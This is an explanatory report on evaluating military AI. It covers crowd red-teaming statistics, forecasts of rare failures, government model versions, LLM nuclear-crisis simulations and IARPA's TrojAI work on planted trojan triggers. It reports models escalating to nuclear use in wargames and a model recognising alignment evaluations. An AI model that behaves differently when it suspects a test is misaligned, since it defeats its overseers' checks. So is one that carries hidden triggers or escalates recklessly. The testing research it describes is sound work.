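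If organizers check the estimate every evening and stop on the first day it looks good, they are likely to stop on a day when chance has made it too low. Li and colleagues also address this problem, with a procedure that gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the organizers check.

A trial of the method used records of real sessions with AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average it took 3,045 sessions to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 percent. This is a lot of testing for a fairly modest assurance. The sessions also came from ordinary work, and testers who set out to cause trouble would produce a different mixture of failures. The method can correct for a test that overrepresents some tasks, but only if the organizers know by how much.

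### How a crowd upsets the estimates

The Good-Turing estimate and Chao's formula assume that each finding is an independent draw from the same pool. That is fairly realistic for a program that generates test inputs at random, but human testers share what they find. Suppose one tester posts a list of tips in a group chat, and others use it to reproduce 30 of the 60 flaws that had turned up only once. No new kind of flaw has appeared and the model hasn't changed, but there are now 830 findings, with 30 kinds of flaw seen once and 50 seen twice.

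| Illustrative case | Chance that the next finding is of a new kind | Estimated total of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Testers work separately | 7.5% | At least 210 |
| 30 rare flaws spread through a group chat | 3.6% | At least 129 |
| Testers present 10 copies of a common flaw as 10 new kinds | 8.8% | At least 253 |

The tips make the exercise look nearly finished, with about nine kinds of flaw left to find instead of 90. Prizes can raise the estimates. If testers earn money only for new flaws, some will report copies of a common flaw as different flaws. If the judges accept ten of these, the estimated total rises by more than 40. A contest with both tips and prizes will have both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

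Ordinary triage distorts the estimates even more. Bounty organizers usually reject duplicates to avoid paying twice for one flaw, but discarding them leaves exactly one finding of each kind. The Good-Turing estimate then becomes 100 percent, and Chao's formula requires dividing by zero. Organizers can easily avoid this by counting the duplicates before rejecting them. They should also record who sent each one and when, so that a statistician can see whether 30 testers found a flaw separately or 29 of them had already read about it.

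In the late 2025 Gray Swan contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The total would have kept rising even if testers were repeating a few methods that worked, and the 63 near copies show that some of them were, so the rise doesn't show that they had many flaws left to find. A graph of new kinds of successful attack against attempts would be more informative, because a flattening curve would suggest that this particular crowd was running out of ideas.

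The estimate of missing flaws covers only those that this crowd could find, even if the testers are honest and don't talk to one another. If none of the 200 clinicians has ever treated radiation burns, the 90 missing kinds don't include flaws in the chatbot's advice about radiation burns, because this crowd would never find them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A different approach is to measure how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a test question will lead to a bad answer, which may be one in 10,000 even when every answer they have seen was fine. They then use only the riskiest questions to forecast how much riskier the worst question would be in a much larger set.

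Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Among 100 test questions, the riskiest has a one in 10⁴ chance of getting a harmful answer. Among 1,000 questions, the riskiest has a one in 10³ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is three-quarters of what it was. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold:

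| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | About 1 in 50 |

The real method converts each probability *p* to −ln(−ln *p*), which turns the pattern in the table into a straight line, and then fits a line through the ten highest scores. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that close are a real improvement on 900 clean answers alone, which only narrow the failure rate to between zero and one in 300.

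The method assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions and that attackers won't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues say they did not test what happens when either assumption fails. The second assumption is clearly false for a military chatbot if an enemy can give it text to read.

The first assumption can also fail badly. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real users' messages marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low.

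Testing can miss a flaw when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one message in a hundred million is dangerous, a test with a million messages will probably contain none, while ten billion messages in real use would contain about a hundred. Extrapolating from the ordinary messages will not help if the model handles the rare ones entirely differently.

Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to train the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. It requires retraining the model, so it is an option for the developer and, with an open-weight model, for a ministry that has the skills.

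Angell and colleagues found a way to measure failures that are rare but not too rare using fewer samples. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the copy, and correct mathematically for the alteration. With 500 samples, they can estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000. With 500 clean answers from the original model, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of one in 167. The method needs access to the model's inner workings, which a volunteer has for open-weight models but not for ChatGPT Mil.

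### Crowds compared with automated testers

AI models can now do much of the testing themselves, and it is hard for people to match their volume. For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous substances, or 1.9 million in all. The nearly 2,000 people in the spring 2025 contest took a month to make about 1.8 million attempts.

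Those 1.9 million questions all served a purpose that the researchers had chosen in advance, which limited the kinds of flaws they could reveal. Writing more of them wouldn't have led the model to discover that a chatbot drops safety warnings from maintenance orders. A person who reads such orders for a living might notice this without looking for it. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded from experience that automation helps testers cover more of the possible risks, but people remain crucial.

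This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because good head-to-head comparisons are scarce. *GreyZone* (2026) runs four automated services through the same 46 scenarios and checks the state of the application afterward to see whether each attack worked. The design is careful, but it compares the services only with each other. A fair comparison with people would need the same model, the same judges and a similar budget. The organizers would also have to publish which kinds of flaw each side found, because totals alone wouldn't show how many kinds would be missed without one side. If a crowd found 120 kinds, a machine found 100, and 60 were the same, then dropping the crowd would lose 60 kinds and dropping the machine would lose 40.

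A crowd can also be less varied than it seems. In the late 2025 contest, a different person wrote all the attacks in each of the four most versatile groups of near copies. A machine that follows a fixed recipe is also narrow, but its attempts can be independent, and it can record every failure and duplicate. The statistical methods therefore suit machines better than crowds, but the estimates cover only the flaws that the machine's recipe could find.

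AI attackers also differ in skill, so a tester with a fixed budget can pay for a strong one or let a cheaper one try ten or more times as often. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two such models and picked the better option 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the model that was more often better would have been right 54 percent of the time. When one option was more than a hundred times better than the other, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

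AI can also do part of the judging. Li and colleagues had an AI judge screen the coding sessions and checked only some of its verdicts against the correct answer. This reduced the number of checks from 3,045 to 896, but because the judge made mistakes, they needed 8,943 sessions to reach the same assurance. The trade is worthwhile if sessions are cheap and experts are expensive, which is usually the case with military doctors. Every real failure must still have some chance of being checked, or the judge could miss a whole kind of failure without anyone noticing.

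The sensible arrangement for a ministry is to have people find new kinds of flaws and machines measure how common each one is. Suppose a nurse notices that a chatbot leaves an allergy out of its summary when the patient's note mentions it only in the family history. A machine can write 3,000 invented notes of that type and compare each summary with its note. If no summary omits the allergy, the rule of three puts the failure rate for such notes below about one in 1,000.

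## Public models and invented scenarios as substitutes

The limit of one omission in 1,000 notes holds only for the chatbot that the machine tested. If that was a public model reading invented notes, a military hospital that runs its own version on real records can't assume the same limit applies. Outside testers nearly always use a public model, an invented scenario, or both in place of the real ones.

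### Where a stand-in can differ

The model is only one part of a military chatbot. Its weights, billions of numbers that the developer set during training, hold what it has learned. The developer usually trains the model further to refuse certain requests. Whoever runs the chatbot then adds hidden instructions, documents to search, connections to other software, and filters that block some questions or answers. A person reads the reply and acts on it.

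| Part of the system | Findings that should carry over | Findings that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and version | Errors the model learned in training, if the weights are the same | Almost anything, after an update or further training |
| Refusal training | Tricks that work on several of the developer's models | How often the model refuses |
| Hidden instructions | Failures that occur under many different instructions | Failures that one added sentence causes or prevents |
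| Retrieved documents | A tendency to obey commands planted in a document | Wrong answers due to a missing or outdated manual |
| Connected tools | A tendency to misread what a tool returns | Leaks through a particular tool, such as e-mail |
| Filters and logging | What the model writes before any filter acts | Whether a bad answer reaches the user, and whether anyone notices |
| Human operator | How often the answer is wrong | How often a wrong answer leads to a wrong repair |

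When a ministry uses an open-weight model, outsiders can test the same weights. If the model confuses two rotor parts on a volunteer's laptop, it will probably confuse them on a secret network too. With a closed model, outsiders have to guess whether the public version matches the military one. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, according to Nextgov, and the product launched at the end of August, nearly two months later than an OpenAI official had predicted in June. A volunteer who tested the public ChatGPT during those months couldn't know whether the military would get the same version.

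Even an insider usually tests only one set of hidden instructions. ChatGPT Mil launched with files, projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot that users set up with their own instructions and documents, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). A squadron might tell its copy to keep every answer under 200 words, and that instruction alone could cause it to drop the safety warnings from a long maintenance order.

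The same weakness can be harmless or serious, depending on which tools the system can use. If a chatbot follows a planted command to e-mail a list of spare parts to a stranger, nothing leaks from a portal with no connection to e-mail, but the finding becomes urgent once someone connects a mail server.

Rules about permitted uses also affect which findings matter. Military Times reports that Navy guidance forbids users from entering personally identifiable information or protected health information into GenAI.mil. Testers in the bias bounty pasted in a roster of officers with invented names, but a sailor who follows the rule can't do the same with real names or a real patient's notes. The model may still be biased, but on this portal the bias would do harm mainly when users break the rule or enter details that hint at a person's sex without identifying anyone.

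### What is known about the government versions

Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and only people who work in classified environments can use them. The change makes sense because an intelligence analyst needs a summary of a document marked secret, while a public chatbot that declines to write one may be preventing a leak.

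The announcement doesn't give refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how narrow the change is. Training a model to refuse less often when it handles secret documents might also make it refuse less often in other areas. If a volunteer finds that the public Claude refuses a dangerous request, this is therefore weak evidence that Claude Gov would refuse it. A successful attack on the public model is better evidence that the attack would work on Claude Gov, since there is less reason to expect the government version to be stricter.

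Anthropic states that its Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the results may have been different. It also claims that they are better at languages that matter to national security, so a mistake that a volunteer finds in the public model's Farsi may not occur in Claude Gov. Anthropic describes Claude as part of "mission workflows" on classified networks through Palantir, so another company's software controls much of what the model reads and where its answers go.

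OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the models in its classified deployment run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and updates, including classifiers that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI also says it isn't supplying "guardrails off" models or ones without safety training. But a model with guardrails can still refuse much less than the public ChatGPT. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", and Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports similar wording about the safeguards on the unclassified GenAI.mil. This wording suggests that the military models refuse fewer requests than the public ones, but it doesn't show how many fewer.

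Less information is available about Google's and xAI's models. Lopez calls the department's Gemini a "special version" cleared for Impact Level 5, and Fortune (2026) refers to military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, but neither source explains how their answers differ from those of the public products. Since an Impact Level concerns the protection of data, the only difference in Gemini could be the computers it runs on. In that case, public Gemini would be an excellent substitute, and Google could easily confirm this.

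### Invented crises as outside tests

In academic crisis simulations, researchers have a public model lead or advise a country in a made-up emergency, so both the model and the emergency are stand-ins. They count as outside testers, although they don't answer an open call.

An early and much-cited example is by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had one model play eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack. They tried five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of

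2ˣ − 4

An act of de-escalation scored −2, and a nuclear attack scored 60, as much as five acts of non-violent escalation. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks.

The study also shows how much training can matter. GPT-4 took no nuclear action in its 30 runs. GPT-4-Base, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions or to be safe, chose nuclear action about 7 percent of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4-Base also received a shorter record of past events, and some of its choices may reflect confusion rather than a lack of safety training. Still, using one model as a substitute for the other would have produced badly misleading results.

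Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, to rerun the scenario that starts without a conflict. They kept the weights fixed and changed only things an ordinary user or office could change. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and tried short additions to the instructions.

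| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model told to weigh its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model told to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A further addition, a 50-word summary of research on escalation, lowered the score by only 8 percent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because such simple changes help so much. But if one added instruction can cut the score by more than half, a different one might raise it by as much, and an outsider doesn't know which instructions the military uses. The experiment also covered only one small model, with ten runs per change, and didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. After writing a paragraph about de-escalation, the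 model may simply have given the answer the prompt called for.

The same instructions can also affect versions of a model differently. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) wrote a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan and gave it to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams. The briefing included three priorities from the president: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't, although they became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire.

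The experts provided a human comparison, which most crisis simulations lack. Out of 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often the experts and GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. However, with only 48 human teams, real differences are harder to detect. The models were also poor substitutes for individual people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and their discussions were implausibly harmonious. A ministry therefore has to recruit skeptical officers to learn how they would handle a chatbot's advice.

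### The newer simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

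Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2 completely. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a deadline, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to the brink of all-out nuclear war. If deadlines made no difference, and its six wins had fallen at random among those 12 games, the chance that all six would be deadline games is

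C(8,6) / C(12,6) = 28 / 924 ≈ 3 percent

So chance is an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the cause either, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines, as Payne acknowledges. His advice to test models both with and without time pressure is still sensible, since staff officers also have deadlines.

One rule of the game distorted its most alarming result. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both were attributed to GPT-5.2, which had chosen severe but lower steps, while Gemini chose the third itself. Payne explains this in his text, but his table of results still lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out war in 14 percent of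 its games, so someone who read only the table would mistake a feature of the scenario for a flaw in the model.

The largest of these studies uses single questions instead of games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the possible answers each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

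In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose actual use in less than 2 percent of responses. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

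GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies, which makes it possible to check how much its behavior depended on the test. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of its games with Payne. A game has many turns, so a fair comparison needs some arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on every turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in

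1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 percent

of games. The real figure was more than twice as high, even though 2 percent is above the rate that Jensen and colleagues found. The likeliest reason is that a crisis builds up over a game and brings the model into situations that single questions seldom describe. Neither number is a property of GPT-5.2 that a buyer could write into a contract.

Tests with invented countries also can't show how a model treats real ones. When the acting country was North Korea, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses, compared with about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries really do have different nuclear policies. Rivera and colleagues named their countries after colors, such as "Red" and "Purple," so their test can't show how a model treats Pakistan. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less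 often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

### Does an invented crisis resemble a staff tool?

A staff officer might ask a chatbot to summarize 40 reports about troop movements and draft three options for her commander, who will change them. Officers don't normally ask a chatbot to run a country, so critics can fairly object that a model's behavior as an imaginary president is weak evidence of how it would do this work.

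Panda and Reddie (2026) similarly object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games produce data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis, which is what wargames are meant to study. They also warn against reading too much into "highly stylized environments". The first point is not a problem for anyone testing a model for military use, since they want data about the model. The warning does apply, because the model was responding to an artificial situation.

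The researchers have replied to this kind of objection in different ways:

- Rivera and colleagues concede that their prompts probably affected the results. They expect real operators to give a model goals and historical background too, so some of the risk should remain.
- Payne agrees that the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He is interested in how the models reason.
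- Jensen and colleagues defend multiple choice on the ground that military planners do prepare several courses of action for a decision-maker to compare. They also say plainly that their format doesn't approximate real use, and that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools needs separate testing.

The last reply is the most convincing, partly because Jensen and colleagues tested one of the weaknesses of their own format. They reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra answer. On arms control, where the models had only been able to cooperate or refuse, the models rejected both options in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. Some of their apparent hostility to arms control therefore came from the limited answer choices. A real staff tool could have proposed conditional cooperation from the start.

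Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because they learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and has little about backing down, and from official statements that exaggerate countries' willingness to use nuclear weapons. If they are right, a military version built on the same weights would inherit the tendency. But Panda and Reddie also note that officials are often more doubtful in private. A classified model that can search records of private discussions might be more cautious than the public one.

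### TrojAI and the substitutes built on purpose

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took a more systematic approach to stand-ins. Its TrojAI program, which began in 2020, looked for trojans, hidden behaviors that someone has trained into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an enemy might tamper with a target recognition model so that it labels any launcher with a certain painted symbol as a farm truck. The model works normally until the symbol appears, so ordinary testing would almost never reveal the tampering, and a crowd could test the model for a month without finding it.

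The organizers produced many unclassified models and planted triggers in some of them. They gave research teams examples of clean and tampered models, and the teams wrote software to tell them apart. NIST then ran the software on models the teams had never seen. Because the organizers had planted the triggers themselves, they always knew the right answer, unlike the judges of a chatbot bounty. The datasets and a leaderboard were public, but the program attracted less outside participation than the organizers had hoped.

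*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of trojan detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the trojan's hidden behavior. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful. Both methods need access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on ChatGPT Mil.

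The detectors worked well on the program's own models but much less reliably on different ones. In one round with language models, the best program from each of four teams separated clean from tampered models perfectly. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators then tried the same four programs on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Some programs still did well, but the worst did roughly as well as guessing. An enemy would have good reason to choose a less reliable trigger if it were that much harder to detect.

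But in an earlier round with models that answered questions about a text, weaker triggers made most detectors only slightly worse. How much worse detectors get depends on the task and the detector, so an organizer can't adjust all results from a substitute by the same amount.

Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked on a new model design but were extremely sensitive to details of training, such as its length. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Even clean models caused false alarms because they had learned accidental triggers, such as an association between cows and grass. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, which supports the usual argument for a varied crowd.

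The program didn't cover language models with more than about seven billion weights, models trained for advanced reasoning, or agents, which are what the department is now buying. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The perfect scores don't contradict this view, because they came from fairly small models with triggers that the organizers had planted themselves. Even when a trojan is found, nobody can yet guarantee its complete removal without damaging the model.

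TrojAI's evaluators learned all this by running the same detectors on a different set of models. A ministry could check a crowd's results in a similar way. Cleared staff would take 100 prompts that made the public chatbot fail and 100 that didn't, and run all 200 on the fielded version. If 70 of the first group make the fielded version fail, and only 4 of the second, the public model is a useful guide. If about 20 from each group do, the crowd's list of failures doesn't help predict where the fielded model will go wrong. The ministry could publish both failure counts without releasing any of the prompts.

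## Why test results change in field use

Even if the public chatbot and the fielded one are the same model with the same settings, and fail on exactly the same questions among the 200 prompts, the error rate that testers measured can be far from the one that mechanics experience. Mechanics ask different questions, word them differently and have less time to read the answers. A difference between test cases and the cases in use is called a distribution shift.

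The effect is easiest to calculate for target recognition software. An evaluator sorts the images by condition, such as clear air or fog, and measures the error in each. Then

field error = sum over all conditions of (share of the condition in the field × error in that condition)

A hypothetical program might mislabel 5 percent of objects in clear conditions and 60 percent in degraded ones, such as fog, dust or darkness.

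| | Clear images | Degraded images | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5% |
| Field | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 60% = 38% |

The program is identical in both rows. Each additional ten percentage points of degraded images adds 5.5 points to the error.

An evaluator who knows how common each condition is in the field can reweight the test results to forecast the field error rate without a new test. Here the error rate rises from 10.5 percent in the test to 38 percent in the field. But the forecast is reliable only if the test measured each condition well. If the test used 200 images, only 20 of them were degraded, and 12 wrong labels out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of about 36 to 81 percent. Even if the 5 percent error rate on the other images is exact, the field forecast then ranges from 24 to 51 percent. With 100 images of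 each kind and the same error rates, the range narrows to between 32 and 44 percent. A test for field use should therefore include far more bad-weather images than an ordinary collection does.

Reweighting fails if the field contains a condition that nobody tested. Suppose a tenth of the field images show snow, half are degraded in ways the test covered, and the rest are clear. The tested conditions contribute 32 percentage points to the error rate, and snow could add between zero and ten more. If nobody knows what share of the images will show snow, the evaluator can't give that range.

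The expected share of images from each condition may also be classified, since a forecast that most images will come from dusty nights gives an enemy some idea of where and when the military expects to fight. Outsiders can still publish the error for each condition and let cleared staff multiply it by that condition's share. They can also publish a break-even point, such as the invented program's error passing 20 percent once degraded images make up more than about 27 percent of the total. A commander can compare that figure with a secret forecast without revealing the forecast.

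The calculation assumes that a system makes the same mistakes in a test as it would in the field under the same conditions, which is doubtful for the newest language models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Anthropic had already described such awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

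### What happened to target recognition

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a failure in 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set.

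The 90 percent was the program's confidence in its own answers. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor, so these numbers don't show that accuracy fell from 90 to 25 percent. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment with a different sensor. The angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so his account doesn't show which of them caused the poor result.

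Simpson was rightly more worried about the confidence than the accuracy. Someone who sees 100 labels marked "90 percent sure" expects about ten mistakes, but in this case would have got about 75. The obvious safeguard of sending every label below some confidence level to a human analyst would have let most of these errors through.

He blamed the training data. The military may have many overhead images and very few from other angles, and it can't photograph Chinese missile launchers as easily as a car company photographs pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images. Evaluators have the same shortage, and if they use artificial images too, they measure error under conditions that never occur in the field.

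The reported accuracy of Maven, the department's targeting platform, has varied widely over the years. A week into combat trials in the Middle East, its first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80 percent of the time, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. According to Katrina Manson's book on the program, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The book also describes the algorithms struggling with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to the review *Point, click, destroy*. If the Afghan images contained no jungle, reweighting the Afghan results could not have predicted the Philippine ones.

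Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy was below 30 percent. The overall figure is hard to use without knowing the mix of conditions. If Maven was right 30 percent of the time in bad conditions, and a tenth of the images were taken in such conditions, it would have been right about 63 percent of the time in good ones. If four in ten were taken in bad conditions, it would have been right 80 percent of the time in good ones, almost as often as the analysts were overall. A commander working in clear weather would use the program quite differently in those two cases. The data are also old and don't measure today's Maven.

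### When the right answer changes

To use the formula, someone must decide which labels count as errors, and the correct label can change while the image stays almost the same. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, including over 100 children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and a wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016.

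Air Force Times reports that sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, saying people had fed stale data into Maven. When Air Force Times published its account that March, members of Congress were still waiting for an official explanation of whether Maven had helped select the school.

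Whatever the answer, the case shows how a test can miss this kind of mistake. Evaluators who checked a system's targets against the same outdated database would have marked the school as a correct military target. They would have needed a newer source, such as the school's own website, to find the error.

Office chatbots have a milder form of the problem. A chatbot may correctly quote a torque setting from the maintenance manual in March, then give a mechanic the same number in June, after engineers have changed the setting. Testers using an old list of approved answers would still mark the June answer correct.

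### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment of 2025, AI tools and human staff drafted options for striking a set of targets with an assigned mix of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. That explains the figure of "about 400 times faster" in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which is the speed per option:

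(960 seconds / 3) / (8 seconds / 10) = 320 / 0.8 = 400

The figure counts every option, including those that wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the group behind the experiment, said the mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of using infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. An evaluator whose scenarios all had clear skies would have had no reason to reject such a plan.

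Somebody has to find these mistakes, and the 400 figure doesn't include the time that takes. An officer who needs five minutes to check each option would spend 50 minutes on ten, about three times as long as the staff needed to write their three. She can take that long in an experiment, but in a war she may check only the first two and choose the better one.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds or less, according to a Washington Post figure cited by Air Force Times. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes an Air Force goal of 1,000 targets an hour. If 100 officers shared that work equally, each would have six minutes per target for all of it, including checking whether a building listed as a barracks is still used as one.

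Time pressure makes a distribution shift worse, because users overlook more errors just when there are more errors to overlook. What matters on the ground is

errors that get through = errors the system makes × chance that the user misses them

Suppose unhurried testers catch 80 percent of the invented program's wrong labels, and hurried officers catch only 40 percent. In the test, the program's error rate is 10.5 percent, so 10.5% × 0.2 = 2.1 percent of all labels are wrong and uncaught. In the field, the error rate is 38 percent, so the figure is 38% × 0.6 = 22.8 percent. The program's error rate rises less than fourfold, but the rate of uncaught errors rises almost elevenfold. Testing the software alone would miss most of that increase.

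### An enemy can pick the conditions

If an enemy learns that the program fails in fog, he will move his launchers in fog. The program's error on those launchers will then be close to 60 percent, even if the region has 300 clear days a year. The average error across conditions is a fair forecast when conditions vary by chance, but an enemy can choose when and how to appear, so a buyer should look at the error in the worst condition the enemy can choose or create.

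Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, where targets are out in the open. His figure is a manufacturer's estimate rather than a test result, but he had little commercial reason to give such a low one. It suggests that success against fixed military sites in Iran would be weak evidence that automatic targeting works on a front line where both sides have spent years learning to hide from drones.

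An enemy can also try to deceive the system. Researchers have shown that a printed pattern can make a camera system misread what it sees, and that tampered training data can plant an error in a model. Laboratory tests of these attacks may make a system look weaker than it is. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers in these demonstrations usually control the data and have access to the model's inner workings. A pattern that works on a clean wall at three meters may also fail on a muddy truck that a drone sees from the side.

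*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why testing the model alone can mislead. It argues that attackers target the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI, and that components that are safe separately can be vulnerable together. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported exploiting the ordinary software around the model. A real attacker would be willing to do both, for example by breaking into a camera's data link to feed altered images to a classifier.

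Sinha and colleagues also warn that many known weaknesses of AI models cannot be fully fixed. Researchers have studied manipulated images for over a decade but have made little progress in making classifiers resistant to them. An enemy who finds such a weakness in the field may therefore be able to exploit it for years, and the defender has to rely on other protections, such as a second kind of sensor.

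### Retraining after the test

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing in the Air Force in 2023. A chapter of their report, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), calls it "a certainty" that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data, and concludes that the military must keep monitoring, retraining and retesting them. The Air Force traditionally checks a system against its technical specifications, then has typical users try it under realistic conditions, and clears it for use if it passes. The report's summary, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), finds no clear line between those phases for AI.

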